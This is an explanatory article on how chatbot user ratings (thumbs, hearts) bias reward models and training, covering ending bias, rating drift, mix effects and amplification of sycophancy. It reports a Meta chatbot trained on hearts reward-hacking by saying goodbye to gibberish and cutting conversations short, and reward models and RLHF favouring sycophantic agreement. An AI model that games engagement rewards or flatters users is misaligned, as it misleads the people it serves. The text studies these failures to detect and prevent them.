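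They describe the two groups of conversations as otherwise indistinguishable, but the endings weren't assigned at random; they depended on what the user said. Someone who snapped "stop" would be more likely to get the abrupt ending, and might have given a low rating anyway. A trial that randomly added or left out the goodbye would show whether the goodbye itself affects ratings.

### Satisfaction carried over from earlier turns

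The models that Nie and colleagues trained on user reactions relied too heavily on satisfaction already visible in earlier turns. If a user has written "haha I love this" twice, a thumbs-up is likely whatever the character writes next, so the model can predict it with little information from the new message.

The problem is easier to see if the model's score $u$ is split into two parts:

$$u(h, y) = m(h) + g(h, y)$$

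Here $h$ is the conversation up to the user's latest message and $y$ is the response. The term $m(h)$ is the average score the model would give typical responses at that point, and $g(h, y)$ is how far this response scores above or below that average. Only $g$ distinguishes a good response from a bad one, but predicting $m$ well may still lower the loss a good deal, especially when happy users give many more thumbs-ups than frustrated ones.

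Han and colleagues describe the same difficulty as a credit assignment problem. When a rating follows several turns, it is hard to tell whether it was caused by the last response, an earlier one, or something the user wrote. With pairwise preferences, $m(h)$ cancels out.

It also cancels when a company uses a thumbs model to rank several replies to the same message, but not when the company compares scores across conversations. Suppose a company keeps the best reply to each message as training data only if its predicted chance of a thumbs-up is at least 80%. A mediocre reply might score 85% after a pleasant exchange and be kept, while an excellent reply might score 60% after a frustrating one and be left out. The chatbot would then learn from many replies to contented people and few good replies to annoyed people, who may need them more.

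Comparing scores across conversations was also a problem for Meta's preference model, which was trained on annotators' pairwise preferences. Its loss doesn't fix the level of $m(h)$, and longer conversations received systematically lower scores. When Nie and colleagues looked for difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average scores, role-play and romantic conversations were overrepresented by a factor of four. They switched to picking prompts where the scores of different replies varied most. Because $m(h)$ adds the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt, it doesn't affect this variance.

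Earlier turns can also affect a chatbot's style without going through the reward model. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so it couldn't reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They concluded that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in its training prompts. If cheerfulness spreads in the same way, replies in happy conversations will become more cheerful, and it will be harder to train the next thumbs model to distinguish ratings of the reply from ratings of the mood.

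### Rating on the way out

Nie and colleagues observed that users typically gave thumbs-ups at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common. They call this pattern "ending bias" and link it to the sycophancy problem that OpenAI had with ChatGPT, although a polite goodbye at the right moment is not really flattery.

Ending bias causes the rating to go to the pleasantries after the answer, which contain nothing useful, whereas the delayed feedback that penalises clarifying questions at least goes to a useful answer.

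Goodbyes can get more thumbs-ups because they come last, even if users aren't in a good mood and don't particularly like goodbyes. Suppose each conversation has ten responses, and 1% of users give a thumbs-up in every conversation, always on the last response. If half of all conversations end with a goodbye from the chatbot, and goodbyes appear nowhere else, 1% of goodbyes get a thumbs-up, compared with about 0.05% of other responses. A model trained to predict thumbs-ups would score goodbyes about 19 times as high as other responses, even though their wording had no effect on the ratings.

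A model that detected endings from the user's messages could avoid part of this error. It would learn that "thanks, good night" from the user predicts a thumbs-up, and that the chatbot's reply adds little to the prediction. But a chatbot's goodbye also reliably signals that the conversation is ending, and a model may learn to use either signal or both.

Ending bias probably varies between products. People often say goodbye to a companion character, but a programmer whose code works may just close the window. Nie and colleagues give no figure for the size of the effect. The best measurements come from Meta's experiment with hearts. A heart is similar to a thumbs-up, but users give hearts mainly for warmth, while a thumbs-up can mean only that an answer was correct.

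### A chatbot trained to earn hearts

Han and colleagues trained the heart model on their million examples, 10% of which had hearts, and then used it to train a chatbot based on Llama 3 70B. They made three versions with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but set the weight on hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

During training, the chatbot wrote four replies to a prompt, a reward model selected the best, and the chatbot learned from that reply. This continued for roughly 10,000 steps, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

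Finally, the researchers randomly assigned real users to one of the three versions in an A/B test with at least one million prompts per version:

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | 95% interval | Responses containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | +0.7% to +18.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | +18.7% to +37.4% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

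The heart model had learned from data in which messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Follow-up questions fell by half in both versions trained on hearts, which Han and colleagues describe as part of a general tendency to close the conversation.

The strangest examples came from the version with the most weight on hearts. When a user typed gibberish, it replied "Bye!", told them to take care and offered to be there if they needed anything. The user kept typing gibberish, and it kept saying goodbye. At one point it answered "You're welcome!", although the user hadn't thanked it. In a separate response that scored highly on the heart model, the chatbot answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day.

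This behaviour was most common when the prompt gave no clear instruction. One likely reason is that each reward model had its own set of prompts. When the chatbot was trained on the prompts for hearts, the helpfulness model didn't score its replies, so a pointless goodbye could still earn a high reward. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

The researchers saw no repeated goodbyes in the version with a weight of 0.1 and recorded it as free of visible reward hacking, but about 60% of the total increase in "bye" had already occurred at that weight. Someone reading sample conversations may notice a chatbot that says goodbye to gibberish but can easily miss one that ends conversations a little too soon.

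Goodbyes can't directly explain much of the rise in hearts. The share of responses with "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points, so even if saying "bye" doubled a response's chance of a heart, the rate of hearts would rise by only about 2%, far less than the actual 28%. Counting the word "bye" misses other farewells, such as "have a wonderful day", but a warmer tone is a better explanation. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

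Shorter conversations could also have contributed. Han and colleagues measured hearts per prompt, and many users give a heart at the end of a conversation. If 1% of conversations get one heart and each has ten responses, the rate is 0.1%. If the chatbot starts closing conversations after eight responses, the rate rises by 25%, to 0.125%, even though the number of hearts stays the same. Counting hearts per conversation or per user would show whether this happened.

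The intervals in the table are probably also too narrow, because they are calculated as if every prompt were independent. One user can send many prompts, and some users give hearts far more readily than others. If the intervals accounted for this, the 28% increase would very likely still be distinguishable from zero, but the 9.7% increase might not be, since its interval already comes close to zero.

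The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on pairwise preferences, so only differences between scores are meaningful, not percentage drops. If the scores kept their original scale, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the heart-heavy version's about 56% of the time. For the version with a weight of 0.1, the figure is about 52%. These losses are modest on average, but the average could hide a small number of useless replies. Part of the loss is probably unrelated to goodbyes, because putting more weight on hearts leaves less for helpfulness.

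### How to test a thumbs model

Scoring the same response after a pleasant history and after an unpleasant one directly tests the effect of earlier turns, provided the response suits both equally well. For example, a user might ask how many grams are in an ounce after either praising the chatbot's last recipe or complaining that it was inedible. The correct answer is the same either way, so any difference in its score comes from the history.

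Adding a wrong answer makes the test more informative. A thumbs model might give these predicted chances of a thumbs-up (the numbers are hypothetical):

| History | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Unpleasant | 50% | 30% | 20 points |

The model always ranks the correct answer above the wrong one, so it could still choose between replies to the same message. But the wrong answer after a pleasant history scores far above the correct answer after an unpleasant one, so the company shouldn't compare scores across conversations. The correct and wrong answers also score close together after a pleasant history, which suggests the model may miss mistakes when the user seems happy.

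Happy users may give more thumbs-ups to the same answer, so a model that predicts ratings could be accurate when it scores an answer higher after a pleasant conversation.

A company can also train a second model to predict ratings from the history alone, without the response. This would help explain the heart model's test score of about 85%, where guessing would score 50%. If the second model scored 80%, the history would account for most of the heart model's accuracy above chance, whereas a score of 55% would mean the response mattered much more.

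The history includes the user's latest message, which may be a sign-off such as "thanks, good night". The company could remove that message and test the history-only model again to help separate the effect of endings from the effect of mood. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the model relied on signs that the conversation was ending, although the latest message can also reveal the user's mood or topic.

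The simplest test for goodbyes is to add "Bye! Take care!" to ordinary answers from the middle of conversations and compare the scores with and without it. The user still has questions, so the farewell makes the answer slightly worse. If the score goes up, the thumbs model is rewarding the chatbot for ending the conversation.

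## How ratings shift between months, tasks and surfaces

Ratings are non-stationary if their relation to answer quality changes over time or between settings. A company's monthly positivity rate may then rise even though its answers haven't improved, or fall even though they have. A thumbs model trained on last spring's ratings may score this autumn's answers inaccurately, and a difference in ratings between two apps may reflect their users more than their answers.

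### Four changes that look alike

Any of four changes can move the positivity rate, and a chart of the rate doesn't reveal which one did:

| What changed | Example |
|---|---|
| The prompts | Term ends, and students ask for holiday plans instead of help with essays |
| The people who rate | A video about AI companions brings in thousands of new users who rate generously |
| Their standards | Users who were delighted by working code last year now expect it and don't press thumbs-up |
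| The model | The company releases a version that makes fewer coding errors |

One change can also cause the others. A model that writes better code may attract professional programmers, who bring harder problems and soon expect more.

The company knows which model wrote each answer and can classify the prompts. It can detect a change in who is rating only if it can link ratings to users. Changes in raters' standards are the hardest to track, because the company would need similar people to rate the same stored answers again months later.

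### Claude's ratings month by month

The Claude data that Sharma and colleagues analysed include the positivity rate for each month:

| Month | Positivity rate | Month | Positivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 75.7% | May 2025 | 81.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.4% | June 2025 | 82.3% |
| December 2024 | 72.8% | July 2025 | 83.7% |
| January 2025 | 77.1% | August 2025 | 83.5% |
| February 2025 | 79.4% | September 2025 | 81.2% |
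| March 2025 | 80.8% | October 2025 | 83.7% |
| April 2025 | 81.7% | November 2025 (part) | 83.6% |

Each full month has about 42,900 rated interactions, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.4 percentage points if the ratings are independent. Chance can't explain the rise of almost 11 points in the thumbs-up share between December and July, and it probably can't explain the September dip either. Claude had 2.7 thumbs-ups for every thumbs-down in December and 5.1 in July. But because the researchers drew the same number of ratings from each month, the table doesn't show whether thumbs-ups became more common or thumbs-downs became rarer.

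Better models are an obvious explanation for the rise in positivity, but the mix of rated conversations also changed. The share about software development, the largest category, fell over the period. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this may be because better models gave programmers fewer failures to complain about. If coding conversations get lower ratings than others, their shrinking share would raise the overall positivity rate. But even if coding's positivity rate were 30 percentage points below that of other conversations, its share of ratings would have to fall by 36 points to explain the whole rise.

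Conversations with disempowerment potential, which users rated more highly than average, also became more common in the same data, but they cannot explain most of the rise in positivity. Their increase accelerated after May 2025, whereas most of the rise in positivity had happened by April. They also stayed below 10% of the sample. Even if their share had grown from zero to 10% and all of them had received a thumbs-up, a positivity rate of 80% would have risen only to 82%.

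Sharma and colleagues considered several causes for the increase in disempowerment potential but did not choose one. The increase coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it built up over several months, and the models alone should have caused a jump at release. The six riskiest topics made up a growing share of the ratings, but disempowerment potential also became more common within those topics, so the mix of topics doesn't fully explain the increase.

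The people giving ratings may have changed as well. Signs that users were vulnerable, such as isolation or a personal crisis, increased more than any other risk factor the researchers tracked. The researchers doubt that users' lives were getting steadily harder. Users may have become more willing to talk about their problems, or a larger share of raters may have been vulnerable. A sample of separate conversations can't distinguish these explanations, since it doesn't follow the same people over time.

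Monthly data can also make unrelated trends look connected, because any two quantities that both climb steadily for a year will be strongly correlated. Across about 14 months, the share of ratings that concerned mental health had a correlation of 0.92 with the rate of disempowerment potential in those conversations, and for software development the correlation was −0.92. Sharma and colleagues note that the first figure is consistent with a preference for disempowering conversations but doesn't establish one.

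### When the mix of tasks changes

The overall positivity rate is an average over tasks:

$$P = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the positivity rate for task $k$, and $w_k$ is that task's share of all ratings. The total can therefore fall while every $p_k$ rises. In this hypothetical case, users rate both tasks equally often, so each task's share of ratings equals its share of traffic:

| | Role-play | Coding | Total |
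|---|---|---|---|
| Old model: share of traffic | 50% | 50% | |
| Old model: positivity rate | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| New model: share of traffic | 30% | 70% | |
| New model: positivity rate | 92% | 62% | 71% |

The new model gains two points in both tasks, but the total drops by four. If only the mix had changed, the total would have been 69% (0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 60%). The change in mix therefore lowered the total by six points, and the better ratings raised it by two. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A change in mix can also hide a decline. If the new model had lost two points in both tasks while role-play grew to 70% of traffic, the total would have risen to 79%.

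At Meta, the ratio of positive to negative labels differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the models that Nie and colleagues trained to predict thumbs ratings could use the task as a shortcut.

The example above shows how well such a model could appear to perform. Imagine a thumbs model that gives every role-play reply a score of 0.9 and every coding answer 0.6, without reading either. With the old model's traffic, role-play supplies 60% of the thumbs-ups and 20% of the thumbs-downs. If a tester picks one answer with a thumbs-up and one with a thumbs-down at random, there are three possibilities:

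- In 48% of cases, the thumbs-up is from role-play and the thumbs-down from coding, so the model ranks them correctly.
- In 8% of cases it is the other way round, and the model ranks them wrongly.
- In the remaining 44%, both come from the same task and the scores are tied, so a guess is right half the time.

The model is therefore right 70% of the time. If role-play shrinks to 30% of traffic and nothing else changes, its accuracy falls to 65%. In a product used only for coding, it would be 50%, the same as chance. Someone who saw these three scores in successive months might conclude that users' tastes had changed. Testing the model on pairs from the same task would show that it had learned nothing about the answers.

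New features add new tasks. Meta added image generation on request in the ninth version of its character chatbot, and in the tenth it let the chatbot decide when to send an image. The chatbot writes a description, and a separate model draws the image. A thumbs-up on a reply with an image may be for the drawing, so ratings from before and after image generation was added measure partly different things.

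### Interfaces, apps and languages

A company can change its ratings by changing how answers appear on screen. In the compar:IA experiment by Chen and colleagues, answers got much worse ratings when they appeared all at once instead of gradually. If a product's ratings changed by the same proportions, a positivity rate of 80% would drop to about 45%. Few redesigns will have such a large effect, but the experiment shows that a company shouldn't credit or blame the model for a change in ratings that coincides with a new interface.

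A thumbs-up may also mean different things in different apps. In Meta's data, it is an emoji reaction to a message from an AI character. People use the same reaction with friends to say "OK" or "got it", so some of these thumbs-ups may acknowledge a message rather than praise it. A thumbs-up button under an answer on a chatbot's website has less of this social meaning. Websites and messaging apps also attract different people and different requests, so a higher share of positive ratings on one is weak evidence that it gives better answers.

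A reward model trained on thumbs ratings may also learn a bias toward one language. For example, if English replies get a thumbs-up in 85% of ratings and Hindi replies in 70%, perhaps because the chatbot's Hindi is worse, the model may learn to score English replies higher even when the user wrote in Hindi. Candidate replies to the same message share a topic but can be in different languages, so this bias doesn't cancel out when a company ranks them.

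Nie and colleagues found this bias in a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons. Meta's characters sometimes answered Hindi messages in English or added translations nobody asked for, and the reward model favoured English replies to Hindi prompts. The team collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model and added training examples based on the failures. On a deliberately hard test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. The researchers don't attribute the problem to thumbs ratings, but a reward model trained on thumbs ratings could acquire the same bias.

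Such a failure can easily go unnoticed in an overall positivity rate. If 3% of ratings come from Hindi conversations and their positivity rate falls by 30 points, the overall rate falls by only 0.9 points, which is less than Claude's rating moved in most months before April 2025. The company would need to check each language separately.

### Reward models go out of date

A reward model can quickly lose accuracy on new data. Nie and colleagues at Meta trained a series of reward models on annotators' comparisons between replies, adding a new batch of comparisons each time, and tested every model on every batch. The table shows how often each model agreed with annotators who judged existing conversations. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

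| Trained on data up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model lost most of its advantage over guessing on a batch dated only 25 days later. The results were worse when annotators chatted with the characters themselves, with the September model scoring 60.8% on its own batch and 50.0% to 51.3% on later ones.

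Two features of the table suggest that annotators' tastes had not changed. The September model's accuracy dropped once and then stayed about the same, whereas gradually changing tastes should have lowered it with each batch. The December model also did slightly better than the September model on the September batch. If annotators had started to prefer what they used to reject, training on later batches should have hurt accuracy there. The batches probably contained different kinds of conversations and replies, and each model learned to judge the kinds it had seen. Nie and colleagues attribute the compatibility between batches to keeping their annotation guidelines largely unchanged.

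The parallel with thumbs ratings is indirect. Users don't follow guidelines, and the people who rate can change from month to month, so a model trained on thumbs ratings might become outdated faster than one trained on annotations. But it might instead become outdated more slowly, because it learns from a broad range of ordinary use, while a batch of annotations may concentrate on whatever problem the team was trying to fix.

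In either case, a company should test a reward model on ratings collected after its training data. A random sample held back from the same months will give a figure like the September model's 72.5%, but in use the model will score replies from the following months, where a figure like 57% is more realistic.

Recent data also help in training the chatbot. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of one chatbot with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the one trained on recent prompts did 10.6% better on their measure of how much active users engaged and 1.6% better on how many people engaged. The experiment tested the age of the prompts rather than the ratings, but it shows that old conversations with the same product can be a poor guide to current ones.

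### Comparing at the same time and within tasks

An A/B test removes most of the effect of comparing different months, because both groups use the product on the same days. Claude's positivity rate rose by 4.3 points between December 2024 and January 2025. If a company released a new version at New Year and compared the two months, it would credit the version with the whole rise. With a control group that kept the old version, it could subtract any rise that also occurred in that group.

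Nie and colleagues report that engagement with Meta's characters grew over the nine months after launch, and that most new versions beat the current one in week-long tests. But they say the model updates don't account for all of the growth.

A control group doesn't make ratings a better measure of quality. OpenAI's A/B tests favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o update that the company later withdrew. If people in both groups like flattery, the more flattering version can still get higher ratings.

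The two groups in a test start with the same mix of tasks, but their mixes may also diverge during the test. If the new version is better at role-play, its users may do more of it, which raises the overall rating even if coding hasn't improved. Comparing the versions within each task helps, although the version may also have changed which people attempt the task. The company can check this by comparing only each user's first rated response, before the version has had much chance to influence what people ask.

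To get a single figure from the separate tasks, a company can apply one fixed mix to both versions. In the earlier example, with half the weight on role-play and half on coding, the old model scores 75% and the new one 77%, which correctly shows a gain of two points. This method is called standardisation, and its result depends on the mix. Take two models with different strengths:

| Model | Role-play | Coding | Total with 30% role-play | Total with 70% role-play |
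|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 64% | 71.8% | 82.2% |
| B | 94% | 60% | 70.2% | 83.8% |

A wins with one mix of tasks and B with the other, so the company has to decide which tasks matter most. Weighting tasks by current traffic is a reasonable default, but it makes rare uses count for little, even those where mistakes do serious harm, such as medical emergencies.

Companies can control the mix in training data too. Nie and colleagues select training conversations by stratified sampling, dividing the data into groups and drawing a chosen amount from each. They adjust the sample by task, language, region and conversation length to match either real traffic or a target. At least 10% of the sample must come from the start of a conversation, and no single character may supply more than 3%. The cap keeps a popular character from dominating what the chatbot learns, but it doesn't stop a thumbs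 model from learning that one task gets more thumbs-ups than another. To prevent that, the company would also have to balance the share of positive labels within each task.

### Giving old ratings less weight

A company could discard old ratings, but then it would have fewer to learn from. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) analyses this trade-off within a single conversation, where older turns provide more data but add error because the context has changed. The faster the context changes, the less history a model should use.

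The same reasoning applies to months of ratings. Say a company gets 400 ratings a month for one task, about 80% of them positive, and estimates the current positivity rate by pooling the most recent months. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, combining chance with the error from out-of-date ratings:

| Months pooled | Positivity changes by 1 point a month | Positivity changes by 0.1 points a month |
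|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 5.5 | 0.8 |

When positivity changes quickly, two months of ratings give the best estimate, and a full year gives a much worse one than a single month. When it changes slowly, the full year is best. A common task with tens of thousands of ratings a month needs little history in either case, but a rare language may need a lot.

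A gentler option is to keep all the data and reduce the weight of each item with age. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, did this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on pairwise preferences without a separate reward model. Their loss is

$$L = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1} \log \sigma(h_i)$$

where $T$ is the current time step, $t_i$ is the step at which someone made comparison $i$, and $h_i$ measures how much more the chatbot favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than it did before training. The number $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps and has only 8% left after 50. A company could multiply the loss for each thumbs rating by the same factor.

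Son and colleagues tested the method on simulated changes in preferences. In one experiment, they spread 10,000 comparisons over 100 time steps, labelled the early ones with one reward model's preferences and the later ones with another's, and tested whether the trained chatbot matched the later preferences. When the two reward models disagreed on nearly all the comparisons and the switch came late, the weighted method was up to about 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO. When the reward models disagreed on 70% or fewer, the two methods performed about the same.

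Another experiment gradually shifted the preferred answers to opinion questions from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The weighted method reached more than 60% accuracy, compared with around 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the chatbot could learn the change itself, made no meaningful difference.

Weighting didn't hurt performance in a test where preferences stayed the same, so it is a fairly safe precaution. But in one set of experiments Son and colleagues chose $\gamma$ using the date when preferences changed, which a company wouldn't know. The company would have to try several values of $\gamma$ and see which best predicts the most recent ratings.

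Weighting ratings by their age also treats all of a user's preferences as equally likely to change. Someone who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones still wants them to be correct. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) designed a system that forgets selectively. A small model predicts how a given user would score each of several chatbots' answers, shows the most promising one, and learns from the user's score. If the prediction is further off than usual for that user, the system lowers the model's confidence about the features of that answer but not about anything else. It then tries more answers with those features until its predictions improve.

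A test of PEARL used PRISM, a collection of scores that 1,500 people gave to answers from 21 language models, and simulated a change by altering some users' preferences. With a moderate change, PEARL did 4 points better than always showing the answer with the highest predicted score, and 3 to 10 points better than methods that forget everything at the same rate. A model that never updated did worse than choosing answers at random.

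Changes in a user's preferences would be much harder to detect from thumbs ratings. PEARL receives a score for every answer it shows and keeps a record of its errors for each user. If users rated only 0.6% of answers, it would get one rating for about every 170 answers, so a user's preferences could change long before it detected the change. A company that removes the link between ratings and users couldn't keep these individual records.

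All of these methods assume that newer ratings are a better guide than older ones. That makes sense if users' standards have changed and the company wants to meet the current ones, but less sense if different people are rating. If people in crisis made up a larger share of Claude's raters in late 2025, giving those months extra weight would move the model towards the responses they rate highly, including when it answers everyone else.

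## How training and model selection amplify the biases

A model trained to predict thumbs ratings may score farewells or flattery only slightly too highly, but training repeatedly moves the chatbot towards higher scores, so the small error can become a large change in what the chatbot writes. If the company also uses ratings to choose which version to release, that choice can increase the change further.

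### From a small bonus to a large change

Companies that train a chatbot on a reward usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that it doesn't forget how to write sensible answers. For each prompt $x$, training then tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model's probability of writing each response $y$, $\pi$ is the trained model's probability, and $r$ is the reward. The first term is the average reward. The sum, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the trained model has drifted from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how large the penalty for drift is.

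At the best solution, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total. That is only true if $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ is the same for every response, which gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this result to analyse training on human feedback. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here, so in their paper a larger value means a weaker penalty.)

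Suppose responses with some feature, such as a farewell, score $b$ points higher than otherwise similar responses without it. If the feature starts with probability $p$ and ends with probability $p'$, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times e^{b/\beta}$$

Meta's heart experiment provides realistic numbers to try in this formula. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, so a reward model that had learned this would raise their log-odds score by about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. If the company used that score directly as the reward, the effect on a chatbot that starts with "bye" in 0.72% of its responses would depend on the penalty:

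| $\beta$ | Odds of "bye" multiplied by | Responses with "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.8% |
| 0.2 | 32 | 19% |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 88% |

The same twofold preference among users can therefore produce anything from a modest increase in goodbyes to a goodbye in most responses. The increase depends on the ratio $b/\beta$, so doubling the scale of the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

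The version of Meta's chatbot trained with the most weight on hearts said "bye" in 2.8% of its responses, a fourfold rise in the odds, which corresponds to a $b/\beta$ of about 1.4. In the version with a third of that weight, "bye" rose to 2.0%, which corresponds to a $b/\beta$ of about 1.0. If tripling the weight had tripled the bonus, "bye" would have reached about 14%. These values of $b/\beta$ are therefore an illustration, not a reconstruction of Meta's training. That training ran for a limited number of steps and mixed in other rewards on other prompts, so it would not be expected to reach the ideal solution for hearts alone.

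The starting probability matters too. A fourfold rise in the odds raises a feature's probability from 50% to 80%, but raises that of "bye" by only two percentage points. Training also can't select something that the starting model never writes. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues point out that if the starting model almost always gives the same answer whatever the user believes, a reward that slightly favours agreement has almost no sycophancy to amplify.

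### Picking the best of several replies

Han and colleagues trained their chatbot on the best of four replies to each prompt, as chosen by a reward model. Suppose the reward model always picked a farewell if any of the four contained one. With "bye" in 0.72% of replies, the chance that at least one of the four contains it is

$$1-(1-0.0072)^4 \approx 2.8\%$$

One round of selection would therefore raise the share of farewells among the chosen replies from 0.72% to about 2.8%. If the chatbot learned to write exactly like the chosen replies and the company repeated the process, the share would climb quickly:

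| Rounds of selection | Replies with "bye" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72% |
| 1 | 2.8% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 84% |

This is also only an illustration, because no real reward model picks a farewell every time, and Meta's penalty for drift limited how far the chatbot changed. The first round gives the same 2.8% as Meta's experiment by coincidence.

With a less extreme reward model, the effect depends on where a reply ranks. If a reply scores higher than a fraction $U$ of what the chatbot would otherwise write, picking the highest-scoring of $N$ replies multiplies its probability by $N U^{N-1}$. With four replies, one that beats 80% of the alternatives becomes about twice as likely, and one in the middle becomes half as likely. No reply can become more than four times as likely in a single round, but drawing more samples or repeating the selection can amplify a bias further.

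### Why a test of accuracy can miss the problem

An accurate reward model can still have biases that training amplifies. Han and colleagues lost little accuracy by training on single responses, though only in data where the topic couldn't predict the label. But accuracy gives little weight to rare features. If 0.72% of replies contain "bye", only about 1.4% of random pairs have it in exactly one reply. A reward model that wrongly preferred the farewell in all of those pairs would lose at most 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. A tester could easily overlook that loss, but training would amplify the error because it increases whatever scores highly.

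### When the reward favours agreement

Training amplifies good qualities by the same mechanism. If accurate answers score higher than sycophantic ones, stronger training makes the chatbot more accurate. Shapira and colleagues tested which kind of answer public reward models score higher. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and the researchers compared the two groups' average scores.

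The reward model scored the agreeing responses higher on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. Shapira and colleagues then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and picked the one with the highest reward. Picking from more replies made the chosen reply more likely to be sycophantic on the prompts where the agreeing responses had scored higher, and less likely on the others.

The reward model therefore favored corrections on most prompts, but a reward model that does well on average across prompts can still make a chatbot worse on those where users are mistaken in a particular way. Strong training can also increase sycophancy even where corrections score higher on average. Because the formula is exponential, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can outweigh many mediocre ones.

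These reward models learned from comparisons, and thumbs ratings may lean further towards agreement because they always come from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour responses that match their own beliefs. If so, the bias should be strongest when people rate responses to their own prompts, since any mistaken belief in the prompt is theirs and an independent annotator may know better. Shapira and colleagues didn't test this conjecture. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the AI researcher John Schulman making a similar argument.

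Training for other traits can also increase agreement. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training models to be warmer raised their rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts, and by 11.0 points when the prompt included the user's belief. A company whose users reward warmth could therefore get a more sycophantic chatbot even if agreement itself earned no extra thumbs-ups.

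### How much sycophancy was there already

Not all of a chatbot's sycophancy comes from training on people's preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. A model first learns to predict text, then learns to imitate example answers during instruction tuning, and then learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers during preference training.

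They ran three tests of sycophancy, which measured whether a model abandons correct answers under pressure, echoes a user's opinions, and protects a user's self-image when giving advice. Each cell gives the change in percentage points during instruction tuning, followed by the change during preference training:

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | −12.5, then −5.4 | −17.9, then +3.3 | −8.1, then −5.8 |
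| Echoes opinions | +20.4, then 0.0 | +8.0, then +2.2 | +12.7, then +7.2 |
| Protects self-image | +35.4, then −2.4 | +31.0, then +4.0 | +27.0, then −0.8 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Instruction tuning usually changed sycophancy far more, though it sometimes lowered it. This is strong evidence that preference training did not cause most of the sycophancy in these models.

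Yang and colleagues' findings are weaker evidence about thumbs ratings because they studied training on comparisons, which don't have the flaws of unpaired data. Some scores were also so high after instruction tuning that they had little room to rise. Tülu's 7.2-point increase on opinions, from 84.8% to 92.0%, roughly doubled the odds. Ratings can also influence a chatbot before preference training begins. Meta's character team uses its thumbs-up model to help rank replies for the examples that the chatbot later imitates, so a bias in the ratings could enter during the stage that Yang and colleagues found most important.

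### Version 12 of Meta's character chatbot

The formula treats the reward for each response as fixed, but a reward model learns from responses that earlier chatbots wrote. Strong training moves the chatbot towards responses unlike the ones the reward model learned from, and high scores for these new responses may be wrong.

Before a release, Meta's character team measures a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the new version's reply above the old version's. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12 reached 70.7% on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. So on internal conversations, the reward model scored the old version's reply higher more often than not. In the A/B tests, version 12 did worse than its neighbours:

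| Version | People who engaged | How much active users engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Nie and colleagues conclude that training had overfitted to user traffic, which pushed the chatbot towards replies whose scores were unreliable. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat any rate above 65% as a warning.

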